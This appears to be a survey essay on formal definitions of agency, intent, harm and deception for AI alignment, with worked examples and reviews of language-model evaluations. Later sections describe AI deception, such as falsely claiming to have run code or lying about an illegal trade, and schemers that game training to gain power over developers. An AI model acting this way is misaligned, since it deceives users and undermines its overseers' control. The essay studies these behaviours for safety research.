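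Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that the room cools down while it is on and warms up while it is off. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. On this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and his co-authors say that for most programs trained by reward, the training process is an agent but the finished program is not, because it no longer adapts.

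### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction but replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function (which assigns a value to each outcome) than by guessing at random.

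For a single decision, they assume that the system chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the system's behaviour, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score.

Their mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse's actual choice an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Scores for several decisions are added together.

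The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In a simulated world with a cliff, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when only one square counted as success and 16.8 when three did, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the system is aiming for it. When MacDermott and his co-authors used a program to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. A narrower goal than the official one predicted the system's path better, because the system was heading for the nearest squares anyway.

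Our thermostat never makes a mistake, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of moving the temperature towards 20 degrees. After the electrician rewires the heater, the thermostat always does the wrong thing, but it still scores 0.69 because always choosing the worst action is as predictable as always choosing the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score instead. A thermostat jammed in the "on" position scores 0 for the goal of 20 degrees but 0.69 for the goal of making the room warmer.

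### Choosing a frame of reference

The jammed thermostat illustrates a more general argument. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take four conditions for agency mainly from earlier work in cognitive science: an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to what it encounters. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not settle, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame.

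A thermostat is an agent in some frames and not in others. We have to decide whether the heater is part of it. The variables we put in the causal model determine whether the thermostat or the room's temperature is the source of the switching. We also need a principle for excluding trivial goals, since otherwise a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The thermostat adapts every time it switches if any change in output counts as adapting, but never adapts if that means changing the rule it follows.

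Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof of their claim. But the other definitions support it. Kenton and colleagues write that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model, and MacDermott and colleagues say that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Abel and colleagues also claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but this is less clear. They suggest that we might choose the frame that predicts or explains best, and anyone who did so would return to something like the comparison of agents and devices.

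### Four verdicts on one thermostat

| Definition | What we have to supply | Verdict on the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | A record of inputs and actions; possible rules and goals, with a prior weight for each | Undecided, at about 1/2 if the rule and the goal are equally simple |
| Adaptation to a changed world | Experiments that change how the variables depend on each other; a list of which variables are mechanisms | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its designers |
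| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | The system's behaviour; the ability to try other behaviours in its environment; the variables its goal might concern | 0.69, the maximum, for the goal of 20 degrees |
| Frame-dependence | A boundary, a set of causal variables, and standards for what counts as a goal and as adapting | An agent in some frames and not in others |

None of the four papers proves a translation from its own definition into any of the others. But Kenton and his co-authors do prove a translation within their own theory, between causal graphs with mechanism variables and the diagrams that game theorists use for decisions. Under certain assumptions, translating a diagram into a causal graph and back returns the original diagram. Translating a causal graph into a diagram and back returns the original graph only in some cases, because the diagrams leave out some of the links between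 mechanisms.

The thermostat also shows that the adaptation test and the goal-directedness score cannot be notational variants. A controller that adapted to the new wiring would be an agent on the adaptation test. Under the old wiring it would get the same score as the thermostat, 0.69, so no cut-off on that score could separate the two. MacDermott and his co-authors give another example, in which they describe the same mouse with and without mechanism variables. The mouse counts as an agent on the adaptation test only when the description includes those variables, but its goal-directedness score is the same in both descriptions.

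Newer definitions have not brought agreement either. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure agency by empowerment, roughly how much a system's choice of action can affect what it expects to observe. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines agency as the capacity to act on predictions, and concludes that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes only a necessary condition, that a system transforms its inputs in a way that can itself change over time, and endorses no single definition. As with the definitions of actual causation, nobody has shown that the new proposals classify the same systems as the old ones.

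### Why the verdicts differ

The definitions disagree partly because they serve different purposes. A tenant who wants to know when the heating will come on can treat the thermostat as aiming at 20 degrees, but an electrician rewiring it needs to know that it will not adapt to the change. Similarly, developers who block one of an AI system's routes to its goal need to know whether it will look for another, and the adaptation test is better suited to that question. A language model might pass the test even after training, since people can tell it what has changed. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) is concerned instead with the mechanism by which a system starts to act, and argues that predicting the system by treating it as if it had goals does not explain this.

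Other differences come from how a system is described. Kenton and his co-authors find two agents in the actor-critic program but only one in a coarser model of it, and they regard both models as accurate. On these definitions, agency is more like provability, which is relative to a system of axioms, than like computability.

The rest of the disagreement looks like the result of unfinished analysis. "Discovering Agents" does not say what makes a variable a mechanism, and its method wrongly counts a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent. The goal-directedness score covers only the conditions in which we observe a system, so "Measuring Goal-Directedness" suggests calculating it under interventions as well. If the heater has the old wiring half the time and the new wiring the other half, the goal of 20 degrees predicts the thermostat's actions no better than chance, and the thermostat's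 score falls from 0.69 to 0. A controller that adapted to both would still score 0.69. With this change, the score and the adaptation test would agree about the thermostat.

### Tests on language models

A further gap became obvious when researchers tried to measure goal-directedness in language models. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier definitions do not separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

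(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers separately test how well the model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured that carefully every time. For example, if random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's actual ones 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

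Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them.

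The tests took place in March and April 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. A low score also may not mean that a model lacks goals. The researchers point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model with such a goal would have a reason to skip measurements.

A model's stated preferences may not help us find its other goals. Researchers can ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and work out a utility function from its answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such a function also predicts how well a model performs a task. The task stayed the same, but success would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges rated the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. The study reports a gap between the measured preferences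 and the models' behaviour. A utility function that predicts a system's choices in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to its efforts in another.

Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem to missing abilities, since a system may pursue its goal sensibly but have a wrong picture of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for an internal picture of the surroundings in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square on grids of between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares, some open and some like mazes. It chose a best move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But when the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs,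 perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were best moves on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were best moves on the map. The researchers attribute many of these to a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

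That is a reasonable way to separate beliefs from goals, but the evidence is not yet strong. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance. The real grid also accounted for about 87 per cent of the model's moves, more than the map did. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the fit, but it also makes it easier for any move to count as a best one. Altering the internal activity directly changed the model's moves only when it was done in every layer at once, which does not establish that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

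*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such method could succeed, because goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either behaviour or internal activity. The thermostat's score does depend on which goal we test for, which supports part of this argument. But once we have chosen a goal and a set of variables, whether the thermostat adapts when someone rewires the heater is a matter of fact.

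## Rival definitions of intent and harm

Knowing that a system has a goal does not tell us which results of its actions it intended. Alignment researchers need to separate intended results from side effects because lying and manipulation usually involve intent. Courts need to do so too, because intent can distinguish murder from manslaughter. Several formal definitions of intent and harm use structural causal models, so they inherit some of the disputes about causation.

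### A bomber's reasons

Suppose a pilot is deciding whether to bomb a factory, and knows that the bombs will destroy it and kill nearby civilians. The pilot values the factory's destruction at +10, the deaths at −4 and the trouble of flying at −1. Flying is worth 5 and staying home is worth 0, so the pilot flies. To find out why, we can ask what the pilot would prefer if some of these results were going to happen whether or not the pilot flew.

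| | Value of flying | Value of staying home |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens unless the pilot flies | 5 | 0 |
| The factory will be in ruins anyway | 5 | 10 |
| The civilians will die anyway | 5 | −4 |
| Both will happen anyway | 5 | 6 |

The pilot would not fly if the factory were going to be destroyed anyway, but would still fly if the civilians were going to die anyway. So the reason for flying was to destroy the factory, not to kill the civilians.

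Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this test into a definition. An agent intends to affect a variable by an action if the variable belongs to some set that meets two conditions:

1. If the variables in the set took the values that the action would give them, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent.
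2. No smaller part of the set meets the first condition.

They use sets because people can have several sufficient reasons. In one example, Louis gains 50 units of utility from each of two deaths. He would plant his bomb even if one victim were going to die anyway, so only the two deaths together explain why he plants it.

In the pilot's case, the factory alone meets both conditions. The deaths alone fail the first condition, because −4 is less than 5. The factory and the deaths together meet the first condition, because 6 is more than 5, but fail the second, because the factory alone is enough. The pilot therefore does not intend the deaths.

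*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) restates the second condition so that it excludes only smaller sets that contain the variable in question. On that wording the pilot does intend the deaths, because the set containing only the factory leaves them out and so no longer disqualifies the pair. Ashton can't have meant this, since the same paper concludes that such side effects are unintended on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account.

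An agent intends a particular outcome only if the agent also thinks it possible and it is the best of the possible outcomes for that variable. Under this definition, a surgeon whose cancer patient dies during a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

### Chance and backup plans

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. Suppose that on one night in ten the raid also blows up a munitions store, which makes it worth 20 instead of 10. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the pilot intends the larger explosion and not the ordinary destruction of the factory, even though the pilot would fly even with no chance of the larger explosion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly concede the point, suggesting that "hopes" is often a better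 word than "intends" when the result is uncertain, and that it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes.

Ward and colleagues drop the requirement and look at outcomes in particular settings, where a setting fixes every background factor. Their definition uses a collection of outcomes and settings such that, if those outcomes were guaranteed in those settings, another course of action would be at least as good as the one the agent chose. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if both belong to such a collection and nothing in the collection is superfluous.

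With the munitions store, flying is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 − 5 = 6. If the result were guaranteed on ordinary nights, staying home would be worth 9, which is more than flying, so on those nights the pilot intentionally destroys the factory. If the result were guaranteed only on munitions nights, staying home would be worth just 2. Adding the ordinary nights would make staying home better, but they are enough by themselves, so the munitions nights are unnecessary. The pilot therefore does not intentionally cause the larger explosion.

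But adding a coin toss that affects nothing to the model can reverse this verdict. Suppose the toss splits each kind of night into two halves. Guaranteeing the results on half the ordinary nights and all the munitions nights makes staying home worth 4.5 + 2 = 6.5, which is more than 6, and removing any part of this guarantee brings the total below 6. The pilot now counts as intentionally causing the larger explosion.

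Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in the agent's own model the decision is an actual cause of it, on Halpern's definition. Their proof establishes the stronger result that the decision passes the but-for test. They count this as an advantage. In their main example, an algorithm recommends videos to maximise viewing time, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm could not have affected whether the user fell asleep, so it did not intentionally cause the user to do so.

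The but-for test works less well when there is a backup. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a second plane is waiting to bomb the factory if the first stays home. Flying is still the better choice. On a night when the second plane is waiting, the pilot's bombs destroy the factory as planned, but it would have been destroyed anyway. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the pilot therefore did not intentionally destroy it. Halpern's definition of actual causation was designed for cases like this and counts the flight as a cause, for the same reason that it counts Suzy's throw. A definition of intentional causing could use Halpern's definition instead of the but-for test.

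Verdicts about intent, like verdicts about actual causation, depend on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits one person and stops. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intended the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, the agent intended the death. They suggest that the second model suits an agent who cannot imagine the person surviving the collision.

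What someone intends also depends on which alternatives we compare their action with. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. He could have taken one that pays the same and would please his parents, or not worked at all. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

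### Foreseen but unwanted results

The law can hold people responsible for results they foresaw but did not want. The Law Commission for England and Wales gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. Lawyers call this oblique intent, as opposed to direct intent. Under *R v Woollin*, a jury may infer intent if death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty" and the defendant knew it. Under the US Model Penal Code, people act knowingly if they are aware that a result is "practically certain", which ranks just below acting with the purpose of causing it.

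*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions of intent on the law. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The aim can be explicit, or it can be implicit if the agent could have chosen an action that it foresaw was less likely to cause the result.

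Taken literally, the clause about implicit aims means that the pilot directly intends the civilian deaths, because staying home was less likely to cause them. Agents would also directly intend almost any other side effect that they foresaw and could have made less likely, which leaves little need for a separate category of oblique intent. Ashton defends the clause with the case of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head and could hardly deny meaning any harm. But unlike the pilot, the shooter has no other plausible purpose.

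Ashton's definition of oblique intent matches the law better. An agent obliquely intends a result if it directly intends something else and believes the result is almost certain, given either the action or the success of the plan. The second possibility covers unreliable weapons, such as a bomb with a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The bomb will probably kill nobody, but if it explodes, the passengers will almost certainly die. The definition also implies that the pilot obliquely intends the civilian deaths.

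Direct intent is more useful to developers who want to predict what a system will do. The pilot would have a reason to find the factory if someone moved it, but no reason to look for the civilians if they left the area. Direct intent is not enough for someone who wants to stop a system from knowingly causing damage, because it excludes the civilians' deaths.

### Two definitions of harm

Philosophers most often say that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a quantity. They choose a default action, such as giving no treatment, and ask how much better off the person would have been under the default, given what actually happened:

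harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual)) | what happened].

Here U is the person's utility and E is the average over what might have happened under the default. If the person would have been worse off under the default, the harm is zero and the difference counts as benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Half of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10 per cent of all patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody. An agent that maximises the recovery rate is indifferent between them, but a harm-averse agent prefers treatment 1.

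Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility in place of a default action, and Halpern's definition of actual causation in place of the but-for test. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

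The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

The two definitions can disagree because they use different baselines. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the doctor was following clinical guidelines and we treat following them as the default action, the doctor did no harm under Richens and colleagues' measure. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the doctor did harm the patient, because the prescription caused an outcome below any reasonable default level. If the default action is instead to give no drug, the doctor also harmed the patient under Richens and colleagues' measure. The guidelines are the right baseline for deciding whether the doctor was negligent, but a patient who asks what the drug did wants a comparison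 with no drug.

In other cases the disagreement is about causation. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels were about to attack the camp and kill everyone there. If the default action is not to bomb, the refugees would have been no better off under the default, so there is no harm on the basic measure. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them.

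For cases like this, Richens and colleagues have a second version of their measure, which counts only effects that travel along chosen causal paths. If we leave out the path by which the bombing prevents the rebels' attack, the drone counts as having harmed the refugees. Beckers and colleagues object that without a principled way to choose the paths, modellers have too much freedom to get the result they want.

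Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm also depends on which alternatives we choose to consider. In one example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob believes that he could have steered to safety if the car had alerted him. If the alert counts as an alternative and Bob is right, the harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle this dispute, but their definition makes clear that it is about whether to count the alert and whether Bob could have steered to safety.

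Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes implies harm where there is none, and that it is too hard to compute except in simple models. They apply their own measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that gives the largest average improvement, a lower dose reduces expected harm by 90 per cent and the improvement by only 2 per cent.

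These figures rest on the cross-world assumption that each patient's random variation is the same at every dose. The variation therefore cancels out when we compare taking the drug with not taking it. If it differed from dose to dose, the expected harm would be greater, although the trials would have given the same results.

### What remains without counterfactuals

Someone who shares Dawid's doubts about counterfactuals can still accept the basic test for the bomber, because before deciding, the pilot can rank flying against staying home while someone else destroys the factory. The test is harder to accept when the raid may fail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then suppose that the pilot stays home but the factory meets the fate it would have met that night if the pilot had flown. This has the same form as Y(1, M(0)), the quantity behind the natural direct effect, and can require the same kind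 of cross-world assumption. The assumption is unnecessary if the pilot's values are additive and the factory's fate affects nothing else the pilot cares about, because the probability of each result is then enough.

Another possible answer is that these definitions use the agent's own model of the world. We can say what the pilot believes would have happened without believing ourselves that there are facts about what would have happened. But this works only for agents that have such a model, and Ashton notes that some programs trained by reward never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

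| Definition | What remains if we reject counterfactuals |
|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner on intent | The test when results are certain, or when values add up as described |
| Ward and colleagues on intentional causing | The same test, but no claim about what the agent intentionally caused on a particular night |
| Ashton on oblique intent | Everything, once we know what the agent directly intends, because the rest uses only probabilities under the chosen action |
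| Richens and colleagues on harm | Benefit minus harm, but neither one separately |
| Beckers and colleagues on harm | Only whether the outcome was below the default level |

Two treatments can differ in harm even when no trial that gives or withholds them could reveal the difference. In Richens and colleagues' example, 80 per cent of patients recover with either treatment and 50 per cent recover with neither, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. The first treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1.

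### Testing for intent by changing the situation

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, on which a system intends an outcome if it would act differently once someone guaranteed that outcome. They prove that this agrees with their first definition if the system chooses the best policy in every altered situation and switches whenever an alternative is equally good. We can apply the behavioural definition to a program without knowing its utility function, by running it with and without the guarantee.

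Ward and colleagues first apply the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put a coin in front of it, it still went to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so it intended to get the coin.

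They then tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. They told it to make the user say "banana" and had the user ask what to eat for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question mentioned a banana, it agreed without hinting. When the question mentioned an apple, it still hinted at a banana. The apple question is a useful control because it shows that naming just any fruit did not stop the hints. These are single conversations, so they illustrate the method but do not measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

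In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive, so the test cannot separate the two effects. A better test would also have the user name C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused then too, its first refusal would not be evidence that it had intended to teach the user.

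## Whether to seek one definition of an alignment concept

Alignment researchers who face rival definitions of agency, intent or deception can look for the one right definition, keep several for different purposes, or put off formalising the concept until they understand it better.

### Definitions that hold up under optimisation

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) argues for seeking the right definition. He starts from a simple plan for making an AI system safe, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train the system to produce the good ones. People sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the system may learn to produce outcomes that only look good. Even if every label is right, the system may learn a goal that fits the labels in training but not elsewhere.

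Neither fault does much damage while the system behaves roughly as it did in training. The damage comes when a powerful system searches hard for outcomes that score well, because it can find ones that don't achieve the real aim. Wentworth tells a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it.

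Wentworth thinks that some measures escape Goodhart's law. Suppose engineers want to stop a device's radio emissions from revealing its secret internal signals, and they require zero correlation between the two. A small invented example shows how this can fail. Let the secret signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the emission be Y = X². Then

E[XY] − E[X] × E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 × 2/3 = 0,

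so the correlation is zero. But an eavesdropper who picks up Y = 0 knows that X is 0.

The engineers could require zero mutual information instead. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))].

The mutual information between X and Y is zero only if they are independent. In the example it is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to specify X, so the device fails the test. If it were zero, no analysis of the emissions could reveal anything about the signals. Wentworth calls a definition this robust the "True Name" of a concept, and wants True Names for goals, optimisation and perhaps human values. With a True Name for goals, researchers could inspect a trained system for goals its developers did not intend.

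In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, one reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Two fair coins, each tossed three times, might both land heads, heads, tails. Judging by those tosses alone, each coin reveals 0.92 bits about the other, although they are independent. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose a proxy V never differs from the true value U by more than ε. If b is the option with the highest V and a is the option with the highest U, then

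U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε.

Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value. The proxy can be slightly wrong everywhere without much harm, but a single large error may do a lot of harm if the optimiser can reach it. Counting nails, for example, worked well enough while the factory made ordinary nails.

This is a good answer about approximation, but engineers still need a reason to believe that the error stays small in conditions they have not observed. For a radio, the reason might be a thick lead wall. Finding such a reason is much harder for a language model, because training produced its inner workings and nobody designed them. Engineers can also overlook a channel, such as the vibrations that electronics make, which another commenter mentions. Even a perfect definition of leakage doesn't help engineers who never think to apply it to those vibrations.

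### One definition, or one for each use?

The inequality compares a proxy with whatever someone wants in a particular case, so it supports having a robust definition for each use but does not show that one definition must serve every use. In the bomber pilot's case, two definitions of intent could each be robust for its own purpose. The one limited to direct intent was better for predicting behaviour, and the one that includes foreseen results was better for preventing damage. If developers penalised a system only for deaths it directly intends, optimisation would favour plans in which the deaths are side effects.

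Wentworth has other reasons to expect a single answer. A True Name should turn up in many different instances of a concept and have reliable relations to other True Names, as force does to mass and acceleration. Finding a definition like this would be evidence similar to the agreement among definitions of computability, but so far that is only a hope. Wentworth's own method is to formalise a concept for one application at a time and unify the results later. A reply in the discussion of Adam Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) recommends at least three applications, as different from each other as possible. Researchers who follow this advice will work with several definitions for some time, whether or not they expect to end up with one.

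### Deception and scheming, defined for different jobs

Recent research on deception uses different definitions for different jobs. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Microsoft for auditing AI systems. Under its test, a system is deceptive if it conveys something that conflicts with the material supplied for the test, or claims more certainty than that material supports, in a way that could change what a user believes or does. A model that falsely claims to have run code fails, whatever its aims. Fogliato and colleagues rejected counting only deliberate falsehoods, because a transcript alone does not reveal intent. They also rejected counting only plain false statements, which would leave out misleading omissions.

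Other behavioural definitions count different cases as deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, excludes cases where a model passes on a faulty tool's result without reason to doubt it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also does not require intent, but it does require that the false belief lead to something that benefits the system.

Researchers who want to know why a model misled someone need a narrower definition. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and will not admit it. This looks deceptive, but the coin toss produced the denial regardless of its effect on the user. Shkolnikov therefore reserves "deceit"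 for misrepresentation that is meant to mislead and to achieve an objective.

We can test for it by comparing two false reports. A model that made the illegal trade can protect its gains by denying it, while a model that did not trade gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours the false denial but not the false confession, the advantage of misleading people is probably part of the reason. Shkolnikov recommends looking at the scores the model gives to each possible answer, because the answer it prints may depend partly on chance.

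Shkolnikov accepts that a broad behavioural definition can be useful for classifying risks. The coin-tossing system should fail an audit, since its users can't rely on its reports. But the choice of definition affects how to fix a system. A system that reports at random needs to become more accurate, whereas one that lies when it benefits from lying needs different incentives.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines deception for another purpose, which is to classify research projects that involve deceptive systems. It adopts a definition by Francis Ward and others, partly because evaluators can test it by changing a system's inputs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The definition also separates deception from persuasion, so projects on persuasion fall outside the classification. A court deciding liability might need yet another definition, depending on whether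 the law requires intent or only foresight.

"Scheming" has a similar ambiguity. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes a system that games its training to gain power later from one that eventually takes substantial action to gain long-term power over its developers. A system of the first kind might behave well throughout deployment, and a system that never gamed its training might acquire dangerous goals afterwards. Finding no sign of gaming during training therefore does not show that a system is safe, because it could still try to gain power later. Redwood Research usually prefers the second definition because it is closer to the risk.

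Evidence from incidents outside the laboratory may be too weak to meet even the second definition. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) scores online posts from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence of "scheming or scheming-related behaviour". This looser category lets researchers record a worrying transcript without showing that the system had a hidden goal.

### Choosing the convenient definition

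If several definitions are available, a developer can report results under the one that makes its system look best. But a developer also has plenty of opportunity to do this with a single definition. Fogliato and colleagues kept their definition of deception fixed and had three language models judge the same conversations. The table gives the percentage of each system's 120 conversations that passed.

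| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge and last when Grok is. Even judges with similar totals disagree about individual conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus passed about the same share of GPT-5.5's conversations, but both failed only 10 of the 36 that at least one of them failed. By contrast, when the researchers generated new conversations with the same settings and judge, GPT-5.5's pass rate stayed between 82 and 87 per cent.

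The number of criteria also affects the failure rate, because a conversation fails if it breaks any of them. Suppose a judge checks ten criteria and wrongly finds a violation of each in 2 per cent of honest conversations. If these errors are independent, the judge will fail about 18 per cent of honest conversations (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Splitting one criterion into several can make a system look worse even when its behaviour has not changed.

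Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found the same problem in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. They scored one set of answers several times, varying the judge and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

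Agreeing on one definition would not remove these choices. A better safeguard is to choose the definition and measurement method before the test, then report how much the result changes under reasonable alternatives. Fogliato and colleagues record every choice in a written specification, and advise against treating a difference between two systems as decisive if changing the method could produce a difference that large.

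The words used can also mislead. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coin the term "glosslighting" for using a familiar word to suggest its everyday meaning while keeping a narrow technical one to fall back on. "Alignment", for example, suggests harmony between AI and human values, but in technical work it often means something like training a model on people's recorded preferences. In their view, speakers need not intend the confusion. Keeping several definitions under one word makes this confusion more likely, so each definition should have its own name. Fogliato and colleagues do this only in part, since they define "conversational misrepresentation" but report their results as rates of deception.

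### Waiting before formalising

Alignment researchers use "deconfusion" to mean making a muddled idea clear enough to reason about. Shimi warns that researchers with mathematical training can be so keen to reach a formal definition that they start studying the definition and forget the idea. Shimi admits doing this with goal-directedness, and writing an essay arguing that there was little need to look at how people would use the concept.

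A second trap is judging a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. An elegant definition may leave out a crucial detail, and a very general one may cover cases that never arise. Shimi still calls formalisation an invaluable tool, and gives the opposite advice to philosophers and most social scientists, who he thinks should build more mathematical models. Carnap recommended the same order of work.

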